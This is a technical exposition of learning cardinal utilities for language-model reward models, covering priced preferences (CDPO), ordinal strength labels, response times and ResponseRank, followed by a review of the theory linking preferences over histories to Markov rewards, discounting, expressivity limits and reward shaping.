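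A real list of judgments is finite and seldom includes such convenient ones. A single judgment that the step from C to B is larger than the step from B to A only puts B's utility above 0.5. Suppose the person also ranks another answer (L), which says to read the leaflet, between C and B. If they judge each step up from C to L to B to A to be smaller than the one before, the last step must be less than a third of the total, so B's utility is above 2/3.

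More answers would narrow the range, but a finite list of "larger than" judgments never narrows it to one value. Utilities that satisfy every inequality on the list still do so after a small enough change. Only a judgment that two steps are exactly equal can fix a utility, and people can rarely be that precise.

Direct judgments of preference strength involve no risk, so a dislike of gambling cannot distort them as it may distort utilities from lotteries. However, the answers have no consequences for the person giving them, who therefore has less reason to think carefully. Economists who accept only choices as evidence would not count such answers at all.

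### Putting a price on an improvement

With money, a person can find an equal step by adjusting the sum until it is worth exactly as much to them as the improvement. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers for the most they would pay to get the better of two responses. If someone would pay $9 to go from a wrong dose to a referral to the pharmacist, and $1 to go from the referral to the right dose, the referral has a utility of 0.9 on a scale where the wrong dose is 0 and the right dose is 1. Prices also put improvements from different prompts on one scale, which comparisons within each prompt cannot do.

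Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who priced over 25,000 pairs of responses. The resulting dataset, CardinalPrefs, takes its pairs from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and from a dataset published by Anthropic. The labellers reported that giving a price took 6% to 10% longer than only picking a response. One pair of answers to a question about data structures had a high price, 6.34, and the worse answer was only the error message "#NAME?". Another pair had a low price, 0.13. Both responses explained what a nuclear family is, and the better one was more formal and informative.

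To fit a reward model to a price w, they replace the logistic loss with

(r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

This loss is lowest when the utility gap equals the price, whereas the logistic loss for a single choice keeps falling as the gap grows. If prices conflict, the fit spreads the error among them. Suppose the labeller would pay $9 to swap C for B and $1 to swap B for A, but only $8 to swap C for A. The best fit changes each price by two thirds of a dollar, to $8.33, $0.33 and $8.67. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, this moves B from 0.9 to 0.96.

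Whitfill and Slocum made the same change to DPO and called the result cardinal direct preference optimisation (CDPO). On held-out pairs, CDPO's reward gaps predicted the prices with a mean squared error 55.92% lower than DPO's. They take this as evidence that prices carry information that the Bradley–Terry model does not recover from choices. But only CDPO had trained on prices, which gave it an advantage on this test. The 55.92% figure is also relative to DPO's error, so it does not show how accurate CDPO's predictions were.

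A more direct test used two policies that differed on only three prompts. CDPO, which used strength of preference, did better overall than DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods favoured different policies, CDPO was right in 91.67% and DPO in 33.33%. These add up to more than 100% because both methods counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. The figures imply 12 such ties, so CDPO won 32 of the other 36 cases. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising.

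### Training on prices

The next experiment used simulated preferences, with a reward model's scores for pairs of responses serving as the true utilities. Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a small open language model, separately with DPO and CDPO. DPO used only which response scored higher, while CDPO used the difference between the scores. CDPO raised the average score of the model's responses 50% more than DPO did, and had raised it more after 2,000 training steps than DPO had after 14,000. CDPO did better than DPO on pairs with larger score differences and about equally well on pairs with similar scores. The labels contained no errors, though, so this experiment shows the value of perfect information about preference strength, which people cannot provide.

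They then trained the same model on the labellers' real prices:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labellers' choices | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Agreement, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Agreement, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Agreement where the difference was in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Agreement where the difference was in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

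Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rated the importance of each difference and sorted the pairs into substance and style. Neither method predicted the labellers' choices well overall, since random guessing would match about half of them. CDPO was right more often where the price was high and less often on style pairs. We would expect this from a method that gives up low-priced improvements to get high-priced ones, so the lower score on style is not necessarily a fault.

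The size of the benefit is uncertain. Whitfill and Slocum give no error bars for these results, and the figures depend heavily on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a tenth of the usual penalty, CDPO's price-weighted agreement was 75.6% and DPO's was 47.2%. With two and a half times the usual penalty, the figures were 28.2% and 22.8%, both far worse than guessing. CDPO was ahead on this measure at all three settings. On tests of factual knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored about the same.

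### What the prices assume

The labellers stated prices but did not pay them. Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier research that found no major difference between stated and paid amounts. Exaggeration does no harm if people inflate every price by the same factor, since that only changes the unit of utility. It would matter if they inflated some prices more than others, for example by naming a large sum for safer health advice because it sounds responsible and costs them nothing.

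The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so every dollar is worth the same to a labeller however much they have already spent. Suppose a labeller has $100 and their utility for money is its natural logarithm. They would pay $9.50 for an improvement that raises their utility by 0.1, but only $63 for one that raises it by 1.0, so a tenfold difference in utility becomes less than a sevenfold difference in price. For improvements a hundredth of that size, they would pay 10 cents and just under $1, which is almost exactly proportional. Linearity is a reasonable assumption for sums that are small compared with what the labeller can spend, but it would understate how much more a dangerous error matters than a minor one.

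Wealth causes a similar problem between labellers, because a richer person may pay more for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum propose dividing each labeller's prices by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If one labeller's prices have a standard deviation of $4 and another's $1, then $4 from the first counts the same as $1 from the second. This is the right correction if the first labeller is only more willing to spend money, but it removes a real difference if that labeller had more medical prompts or cares more about the quality of answers.

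The paper justifies this step with its theorem that one can multiply a reward by any positive constant. But the theorem requires the same constant for every prompt. Giving each labeller their own constant changes the trade-off between prompts labelled by different people. In the training data, only one labeller priced each pair, so we cannot tell from these prices whether two labellers differ because they use money differently or because they saw different pairs. On a small separate set that labellers shared, their answers agreed about 67% of the time.

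CardinalPrefs includes both sums of money and a second kind of label, for which Whitfill and Slocum gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and asked people to value others relative to it. The reference method avoids the effect of wealth, but people have to judge ratios between improvements without a familiar unit.

### "Slightly better" and "much better"

A label such as "slightly better" is easier to give than a price. If a labeller is consistent, every pair they call "significantly better" has a larger utility gap than every pair they call "slightly better", so 100 pairs with each label provide 10,000 comparisons of gaps. But the labels are only ordinal, so if they are numbered 1, 2 and 3, a gap labelled 3 isn't necessarily three times as large as a gap labelled 1.

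Engineers have often chosen the numbers for each grade of preference strength themselves. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of doing this. One adds a larger margin to the Bradley–Terry loss for a stronger preference, and another gives strong preferences more weight. A third treats four grades as choice probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this fixes the utility gaps in advance at 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6.

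Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data, using a statistical method called ordinal regression. In their model, a labeller perceives the reward gap between two responses plus some noise, and gives the label whose range contains the result. With logistic noise, the probability of a label no higher than k is

P(label ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ζₖ − s)))

where s is the reward gap and ζₖ is the threshold at the top of grade k. Subtracting the value for one grade from the value for the next gives the probability of each label. For example, suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 in one direction and −0.5, −1.5 and −3 in the other, and response 1 has a reward 2 higher than response 2:

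| Label | Range of perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Response 2 is better, by any amount | Below −0.5 | 7.6% |
| About equal | −0.5 to 0.5 | 10.7% |
| Response 1 is slightly better | 0.5 to 1.5 | 19.5% |
| Response 1 is better | 1.5 to 3 | 35.4% |
| Response 1 is significantly better | Above 3 | 26.9% |

Training fits the rewards and thresholds together to maximize the probability of the labels. The spacing of the thresholds therefore depends on the assumed noise, just as utilities inferred from choice frequencies depend on the link function.

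Consistent answers also cause the same problem for this model as for Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some rewards and thresholds put every training pair in the right range, then multiplying all of them by a number greater than 1 always reduces the loss. To stop the rewards and thresholds from growing without limit, they penalize large thresholds. In one version of the model, they also require the thresholds to be symmetric around zero, so that swapping the two responses only reverses the direction of the label.

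They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which grade preference strength on a seven-point scale. They tested them on two benchmarks that check whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The symmetric version of ordinal regression had the best overall score in seven of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Older methods with hand-picked numbers were best in four, and another version of ordinal regression was best in one. Each result comes from a single random seed, so some wins could be due to chance.

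Whether the model predicts strength matters more for recovering cardinal utilities. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to finished reward models trained with the older methods. The best of these predicted the exact grade 16.1% of the time, not far above the 14.3% expected from random guessing among seven grades, and came within one grade 48.7% of the time. The symmetric version predicted the exact grade 60.2% of the time on its own training data, so part of what it learned did not generalise.

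It also made 35% fewer ranking errors than plain Bradley–Terry on one benchmark, 282 against 433. When it scored the worse response higher, the average difference in reward was 0.501, compared with 3.827 for Bradley–Terry. Afsharrad and colleagues present this 87% reduction as a sign of better calibration, but the two models' rewards may be on different scales. Multiplying all of a model's rewards by ten makes every error ten times larger without changing how it ranks responses. Dividing each error by the model's typical reward gap between responses would give a fairer comparison.

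In another test, they randomly moved every training label up or down by one grade. The benchmark average stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for the original labels. The method is evidently robust to this kind of mistake. The result also suggests that the benchmark is a poor test of whether a model has learned the sizes of the gaps, since such large changes barely affected the score.

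### What response times reveal

People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better. Psychologists have found this for judgments with a correct answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours. One explanation is the drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence about two options until it favours one strongly enough. A larger utility gap makes this evidence build up faster on average, so the person chooses sooner.

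Response times can therefore distinguish gaps that choice frequencies cannot. With one setting of the drift-diffusion model, gaps of 1, 2 and 4 lead the person to pick the better option 88%, 98% and 99.97% of the time. Telling the last two frequencies apart would take many trials. But the average decision times are 0.76, 0.48 and 0.25 seconds, so doubling the gap from 2 to 4 cuts the time almost in half.

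Response times can also make up for not knowing the shape of the noise. Suppose that when someone compares A and B, A seems better by 1 60% of the time and B seems better by 2 the other 40%. They choose A more often, but A's average advantage is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so B has the higher utility. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) points out that we can't infer anything about which option is better from choice frequencies alone unless we assume something about the noise. Response times would be a sign of the problem here, because this person would choose B faster than A.

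Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a larger momentary gap always leads to a faster choice, but they do not assume any particular curve. Let p be the probability of choosing x over y, and let Fₓ(t) and Fᵧ(t) be the proportions of x choices and y choices that take no longer than t. They prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if, for every time t,

Fᵧ(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × Fₓ(t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p shows that, for every time limit, the condition requires at least as many trials to have ended in x as in y. Choices within a time limit are those where the momentary gap was above a certain size, so gaps of any given size or more must favour x at least as often as they favour y. The average gap then cannot favour y. In the example, if B choices take one second and A choices take two, then after a second and a half 40% of trials have ended in B and none in A, so the condition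 fails.

This result identifies the better option but not the size of the gap. To compare gaps, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add the assumption that the noise is symmetric. Suppose someone picks A over C in 80% of trials, and the average gap is v. By symmetry, the gap on a given trial is above 2v as often as it is below 0, which is 20% of the time. Those trials are the fastest quarter of the A choices, so the slowest response time in that quarter is how long the person takes when the gap is 2v. If they pick B over C in 60% of trials, the choice made at twice the average gap is two thirds of the way through the B choices, ordered from fastest to slowest.

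If the two times are 1.5 and 4 seconds, the gap between A and C is larger than the gap between B and C, so A is better than B, although nobody asked the person to compare them. The same calculation can rank the gaps of pairs with no option in common, as long as the relation between gap and speed is the same for all pairs. Response times would then supply the judgments that difference measurement needs, without anyone asking for them.

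If the noise also has the same shape for every pair, we can use the response times to predict how often the person would choose A over B. In the example, the relevant response time is 83% of the way through the B choices. If that time is 5 seconds, and 90% of the A choices were faster, the prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. None of this requires the noise to follow a normal or logistic curve.

The method needs many repeated choices between the same options, which preference datasets for language models rarely contain. It also requires response speed to depend only on the utility gap. A labeller may spot a spelling mistake at once but need several minutes to check a dose, so the less important correction would appear to have the larger utility gap.

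### ResponseRank

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that can use a single response time for each comparison. It groups comparisons whose response times should be roughly comparable, such as all those by one labeller. Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of the times, not the number of seconds between them. Because it doesn't compare times across groups, it never treats one labeller's hard choice, made in 8 seconds, as easier than another's easy choice, made in 10.

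To train the reward model, Kaufmann and colleagues use the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings. They add an artificial item with a score of 0 to the bottom of each ranking, so that the winner of every comparison should have a higher reward than the loser. For two comparisons with reward gaps s₁ and s₂, where the first was faster, the probability of the ranking is

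e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1)

The formula gives a probability of 49% for gaps of 2 and 1, and 31% for gaps of 1 and 1, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. If a group has only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability, so engineers can mix comparisons that have response times with others that don't.

Kaufmann and colleagues cite Suppes and Winet's theorem to explain why a ranking of utility gaps can be enough to determine utilities up to a linear transformation. They measure how well a model recovers the gaps by correlating the true and predicted gap sizes across pairs, ignoring direction. A score of 1 means that the predicted sizes are an increasing linear function of the true ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

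In simulations with known utilities, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% of the data to match Bradley–Terry trained on the full set. When both were trained on the full set, with choices and response times from a drift-diffusion model, ResponseRank's gap correlation was 0.56 and Bradley–Terry's was 0.50. With a simpler, less noisy model of response times, the correlations were 0.68 and 0.53. Shuffling the response times reduced ResponseRank's correlations to 0.23 and 0.26. Ranking all the comparisons together, even though the simulated labellers worked at different speeds, reduced them to 0.33 and 0.38, below Bradley–Terry's. Using response times can therefore be worse than ignoring them if the comparisons are grouped wrongly.

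The results were different with real labellers. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models, with four workers judging each pair. They found that response times did not help, and they suggest this may be because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities separately and write justifications, which added to the recorded time. When they ranked comparisons by whether a worker had called the preference clear or slight, the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

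The best signal was how many of the four workers agreed. Using it raised the RewardBench 2 score by 3.0 points over Bradley–Terry and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement measures how often people choose a response, so it cannot distinguish a small improvement that everyone notices from a large one. The workers might also split two against two even though each has a strong preference.

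## When preferences over histories yield a step-by-step reward

The methods described so far attach a number to each outcome. For an agent that acts over time, an outcome is a whole history, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each step. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of these rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows which preferences make this true.

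The derivation starts from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories of any finite length, where each step is an observation followed by an action. An environment and a policy together produce a lottery over histories, so these preferences also rank policies. For tasks without a fixed end, one policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every history length from some point on.

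### A reward that always exists

If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a cardinal utility u for whole histories. The designer can then reward each step by the change in utility it causes:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Here h·t is the history h followed by the step t. Suppose a cleaning robot's history has utility 0 at the start, 1 after the robot cleans a patch of floor, 2 after it cleans another, and −18 after it breaks a vase. The rewards for the three steps are 1, 1 and −20, which add up to −18. The total always equals the utility of the whole history minus the utility of the empty history, because the utilities in between cancel.

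This reward depends on everything that happened before the step. With 50 possibilities at each step, there are almost 10¹⁷ histories of ten steps, and each could need its own reward value. Some goals also require unlimited memory. If a patrol robot's history has utility 1 when the robot has visited two rooms equally often and 0 otherwise, the reward for the next visit depends on the difference between the two counts, which can grow without limit. Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to compute such a reward.

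A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, so 50 possible steps need just 50 rewards. If we treat each word of an answer as a step, a reward model that scores the finished answer is closer to u than to a Markov reward.

### When the past can be ignored

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, begin with a condition they call memorylessness. Let L and M be lotteries over what happens from the current state onwards, and let τ be any history that leads to that state. Then

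τ·L ≽ τ·M exactly when L ≽ M

So the robot's past may affect how good its situation is, but not which future is better.

This condition already determines much of the form of the utility function. For any step t, u(t·L) and u(L) rank the possible futures L in the same order, and both are expected utilities. By the uniqueness part of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, one must be a positive affine transformation of the other:

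u(t·L) = r(t) + m(t)u(L)

Each step therefore has a reward r(t) and a positive multiplier m(t) on everything that follows. Suppose the robot can take a step with reward 1 and multiplier 0.1, or one with reward 0 and multiplier 1. If nothing follows, the first step is better. If cleaning worth 5 follows, the totals are 1.5 and 5, so the second step is better.

A plain sum of rewards requires a stronger condition, additivity. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be two histories that end in the same state. For any probability p, any futures L and M from that state, and any other lotteries N and K,

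p(τ₁·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₁·M) + (1 − p)K

must hold exactly when

p(τ₂·L) + (1 − p)N ≽ p(τ₂·M) + (1 − p)K

Because N and K can differ, this condition constrains both the direction and the size of the gap between L and M. If L is slightly better than M after one past and much better after another, some choice of N and K will reverse the preference.

To see why additivity makes every multiplier 1, take a coin flip between a future τ and the empty history ε, which means stopping at once. The flip is exactly as good as the same flip with heads and tails swapped. Additivity allows us to put a step t before the outcome on heads in both flips, which gives

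½(t·τ) + ½ε ~ ½t + ½τ

where ~ means that the two are equally good. With u(ε) = 0, the expected utilities are equal only if r(t) + m(t)u(τ) = r(t) + u(τ). So m(t) = 1 whenever u(τ) is not 0. If every possible future is exactly as good as stopping, the multiplier makes no difference and can also be 1.

Additivity lets a designer judge parts of a task separately. If one way of doing the first half is better than another, and the same is true of the second half, then combining the two better halves is better than combining the two worse ones. Additivity also lets the designer work out the utility of a later part using only preferences over histories from a single starting state, by subtracting the utility of what came before from the utility of the whole.

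### Discounting and the Markov Reward Theorem

Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply later rewards by a discount factor below 1, so that a reward is worth more if it comes sooner. A plain sum gives every reward the same weight whenever it comes, so Bowling and colleagues propose an axiom called temporal γ-indifference, which allows each step t to have its own discount γ(t) between 0 and 1.

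The axiom extends the lottery test for equal gaps. For any two lotteries over histories, A and B, the following must be equally good:

- a chance 1/(1 + γ(t)) of t·A, and otherwise B
- a chance 1/(1 + γ(t)) of t·B, and otherwise A

So putting t before both A and B multiplies the difference in their utilities by γ(t). If γ(t) is 1, both lotteries are coin flips, and the person doesn't mind which of the two histories the extra step delays.

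The formula for rewards follows in two lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and define r(t) as the utility of the step t on its own. Let A be any history h, and let B be the empty history. Since the two lotteries are equally good,

u(t·h) / (1 + γ(t)) = r(t) / (1 + γ(t)) + γ(t)u(h) / (1 + γ(t))

and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃), a discounted sum of Markov rewards.

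Conversely, if the formula holds, u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) equals r(t) for every history h, and equating this expression for two histories gives the axiom. This proves the Markov Reward Theorem: preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if some Markov reward r and discount γ represent them through this formula. The reward is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, and the discount is the one in the axiom.

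An ordinary cardinal utility also lets us move the zero point, but here the zero point is fixed by the empty history. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would change the preferences. With no discounting, it would add 10 to a ten-step history and 20 to a twenty-step one, so a slow robot's history could end up ranked above a fast one's. Markov rewards are therefore more like lengths than temperatures in Celsius, and it makes sense to call one step twice as good as another.

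The designer doesn't have to choose the discount separately, because the preferences determine it:

γ(t) = (u(t·A) − u(t·B)) / (u(A) − u(B))

Suppose a clean room has utility 10, waiting a minute has utility −1, and waiting a minute and then getting a clean room has utility 8. With the clean room as A and the empty history as B, the discount for waiting is (8 − (−1)) / 10 = 0.9. An ordinary step might have a discount of 1, and a step that ends the task might have a discount of 0.

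Bowling and colleagues outline an algorithm that ranks each step taken once and each step taken twice, then finds the utilities of these histories through break-even lotteries. Since u(t·t) = (1 + γ(t))r(t), dividing by r(t) and subtracting 1 gives the discount γ(t). If r(t) is 0, the designer must put a different history after t. For 50 possible steps, the designer measures about 100 short histories. This is enough only because of the axiom, which the algorithm assumes without testing.

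Silviu Pitis had derived discounting from axioms in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). He argued that a single fixed discount cannot represent every rational preference, and gave conditions under which the discount should depend on the state and action. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh credit him with a result equivalent to their theorem on rewards and multipliers, although his preferences were over pairs of states and policies rather than histories.

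People's attitudes to time can violate these conditions. Someone might choose $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 101 days over $100 in 100 days. Bowling and colleagues discuss a close variant, in which the person prefers the later $110 until the 100 days have passed, then changes their mind. If each day of waiting is a step, waiting 100 days multiplies the gap in value between the two options by γ¹⁰⁰, which can shrink the gap but not reverse it.

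### "Do a or b, but not both"

Suppose an assistant can recommend medicine a or medicine b. Either works alone, but together they cancel each other out. The designer gives a history utility 1 if the assistant recommends exactly one of them and 0 if it recommends both or neither. These utilities satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but no Markov reward can represent them. The utility of recommending a and then b would have to be

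u(a·b) = r(a) + γ(a)u(b)

which is 0 = 1 + γ(a) × 1, so γ(a) would have to be −1. The theorem allows only values from 0 to 1. A negative discount would mean that recommending a reverses the order of the possible futures, and here it does. Before the assistant recommends a, recommending b is better than stopping, but afterwards it is worse. This violates memorylessness too, so even a multiplier above 1 would not help.

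The problem disappears if the state includes what the assistant has already recommended. The following rewards then work without discounting:

| Already recommended | Reward for a | Reward for b |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Only a | 0 | −1 |
| Only b | −1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Recommending a and then b now earns 1 − 1 = 0. Each number in the table is the change in utility from the history-dependent reward, but four states are enough to record everything about the past that matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state whenever preferences depend on it. How practical this is depends on the goal, since tracking two medicines takes only four states but tracking the patrol robot's visits takes infinitely many.

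The designer may also observe things the agent does not. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to this case by applying the axioms to the designer's histories. A designer who remembers the recommendations can therefore supply the right rewards, but an assistant that forgets them still cannot tell whether recommending b will help.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), David Abel and colleagues asked which tasks a Markov reward can express when the environment's states are already given. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel's group considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. For each, there are some tasks that no Markov reward can express.

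In one kind of counterexample, whether an action is good depends on what the agent does elsewhere. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms and can sweep or mop in each. The designer wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't mind which room gets which. If a Markov reward made both acceptable policies optimal, sweeping and mopping would both be optimal in each room. Sweeping both rooms would then also be optimal, which the designer doesn't want. Bowling and colleagues show that such a task violates temporal γ-indifference, and the repair is the same as for the two medicines.

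In the other kind of counterexample, the designer requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce the same histories, so no reward based on what happens can distinguish them. This objection to rewards is weaker because it applies only if the designer cares about behaviour that will never occur.

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying objectives. One counts as at least as expressive as another only if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. The paper's version of Markov rewards has a fixed discount below 1.

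Suppose a designer cares only about whether a vase ever breaks. A robot that never touches it scores 1. A robot with any constant chance above zero of breaking it each minute, even one in a million, will almost certainly break it eventually, so it scores 0. The score therefore jumps from 0 to 1 when the chance reaches zero. Subramani and colleagues prove that Markov rewards with a fixed discount cannot produce such jumps, because a tiny change to the policy causes only a tiny change in the expected total reward. Linear temporal logic, which uses formulas about what happens always or eventually, can produce them, and so can long-run average rewards.

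These alternatives also have limits. A temporal formula is either true or false of a history, so in an environment without chance it cannot put three deterministic policies in strict order. Long-run averages ignore anything that happens only at the start. Reward machines use a finite set of memory states to determine which rewards apply, and the table for the two medicines is a small example. They can express every ranking that Markov rewards can, but they also cannot produce jumps.

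The limits of Markov rewards depend partly on the kind of discounting. Bowling and colleagues' version allows a reward of −1 and a discount of 0 for breaking the vase, and a reward of 0 and a discount of 1 for every other step. This ranks the robot that never touches the vase first. Among the others, it ranks robots with a lower chance of breaking the vase higher, because they are less likely to have broken it after any finite time. The designer's original score treats all these other robots as equally bad, so the two rankings differ slightly.

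Subramani and colleagues also prove that a function of a history's discounted total can express as much as an arbitrary utility over histories. If the rewards are digits from 1 to 8 and the discount is 0.1, for example, a total that begins 3.141 shows that the first four rewards were 3, 1, 4 and 1. The total can encode the whole history, and a suitable function can convert it into any utility. Such a function may change sharply between neighbouring totals, which would make it very hard to optimise. Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable in general.

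### Preferences that no reward expresses

A history-dependent reward can express any preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but some reasonable goals violate those axioms. Bowling and colleagues give the example of maximising one reward while keeping the expected total of another within a limit.

Suppose a designer wants the most helpful assistant that makes dangerous errors in at most 0.5% of conversations. Assistant X has a helpfulness of 5 and makes no dangerous errors, while assistant Y has a helpfulness of 10 and an error rate of 1%. The designer prefers X. Now suppose half of all conversations go to a third assistant that refuses every request, with a helpfulness of 0 and no errors. If Y handles the other half, the average helpfulness is 5 and the error rate is 0.5%, which is within the limit, whereas with X the average helpfulness is only 2.5. The designer now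 prefers the mixture with Y. This reversal violates independence, so no utility over histories can represent the designer's goal.

A penalty on variance can have a similar effect. In another of Bowling and colleagues' examples, an agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer subtracts three times the variance from the expected total, always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward makes the total exactly 1 every time, so it scores 1. The best second action therefore depends on the first reward, which Bowling and colleagues attribute to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. Adding the first reward to the state allows a Markov reward to produce this behaviour, but it doesn't make the whole preference expressible, because variance penalties also violate independence. A lottery between two different guaranteed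 totals has variance, although neither total has any on its own.

An agent can still have an optimal policy when no reward expresses the preferences. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) prove this for tasks with a finite number of steps in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. They call a policy optimal if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history that can occur. Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee such a policy. In their counterexample, the best plan at the start is to avoid a certain action, but after one possible first step the best plan is to take it.

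They rule this out with a condition called consistency. If A is at least as good as B, mixing each with the same third lottery must leave A's mixture at least as good as B's. This is weaker than independence because it allows mixing to turn a strict preference into a tie. If preferences over the histories that can occur are complete, transitive and consistent, there is an optimal policy that never randomises. A designer can find it by working backwards from the last step and choosing, at each history, an action at least as good as every alternative.

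Colaço Carr and colleagues illustrate the difference with an unacceptable event. Any policy with no chance of the event (a risk-free policy) is better than any policy with some chance of it. The preferences rank risk-free policies by expected utility and the rest only by the probability of the event. Suppose X and Y are risk-free policies and X is better. If we mix each with the same risky policy, half and half, both mixtures carry the same risk, so they tie. The tie violates independence but not consistency, so an optimal policy exists even though no reward, including a history-dependent one, can express the preferences.

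The example also has a practical weakness. If every available assistant has some chance of making a fatal error, this preference ranks the one with the lowest chance first, even if that assistant never answers a question.

A reward can still make the best policy optimal without expressing the designer's preferences. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that if a designer already knows the right action in every state, they can give a reward of 1 for taking it and −1 otherwise. If the policy depends on the whole history, the reward can too. But a designer usually trains an agent because they don't know the best policy. Training also often stops short of the optimum, so the reward has to distinguish better imperfect policies from worse ones. Subramani and colleagues therefore compare rankings of policies instead of only the best ones.

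### Reward shaping

Different rewards can also produce the same ranking of policies. Engineers use this fact in reward shaping, where they add rewards to make a task easier to learn. Suppose a robot gets 10 points only when it reaches its charger. It might wander for a long time before it earns anything, so an engineer adds 1 point for each step towards the charger. The robot can then earn points indefinitely by stepping back and forth. If the engineer also subtracts 1 point for each step away, a round trip earns nothing.

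More generally, the engineer can choose any bounded function Φ of the state, called a potential, and add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is a fixed discount. Over n steps starting from s₀, the discounted additions come to

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

because everything in between cancels. If the task never ends and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero. If the task ends, setting Φ to 0 in the final state removes it. Every policy that starts from s₀ then loses exactly Φ(s₀), so their ranking stays the same.

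Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a difference in potential can be the whole utility for goals where only the result matters, as in chess. In gymnastics, by contrast, how you get there matters too.

Shaping changes more than the scale of the rewards, but this doesn't contradict the Markov Reward Theorem, which concerns preferences over all lotteries over histories, including unfinished ones. Suppose there is no discounting, a doorway has a potential of 1, and the robot's starting point and the charger have a potential of 0. Shaping then adds 1 point to a history that stops in the doorway and nothing to one that continues to the charger. So the shaped reward may rank unfinished histories differently while ranking complete runs the same way.

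| What must stay the same | Safe changes to the reward |
|---|---|
| Preferences over all lotteries over histories | Multiplying every reward by the same positive number |
| Ranking of policies from each starting state | The same, and adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) |
| Best policy in one environment | Any change that keeps that policy best |

Adding a constant to every reward shows the difference between the first two rows. With a discount of 0.9, adding 1 to every reward is the same as shaping with a constant potential of −10, since 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and is harmless if the task never ends. If the task can end, the potential must be 0 in the final state, so adding 1 to every reward is no longer a shaping term and may reward the robot for taking longer.

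The last row allows changes that would be unsafe elsewhere. If the cleaning robot can earn 1 point at a 1% risk of breaking the vase, it should leave the patch dusty whether the penalty is 200 or 300. At a 0.4% risk, however, the expected losses are 0.8 and 1.2, so it should clean the patch if the penalty is 200 but not if it is 300. Seeing the right behaviour in one environment is therefore weak evidence that the sizes of the rewards are right.

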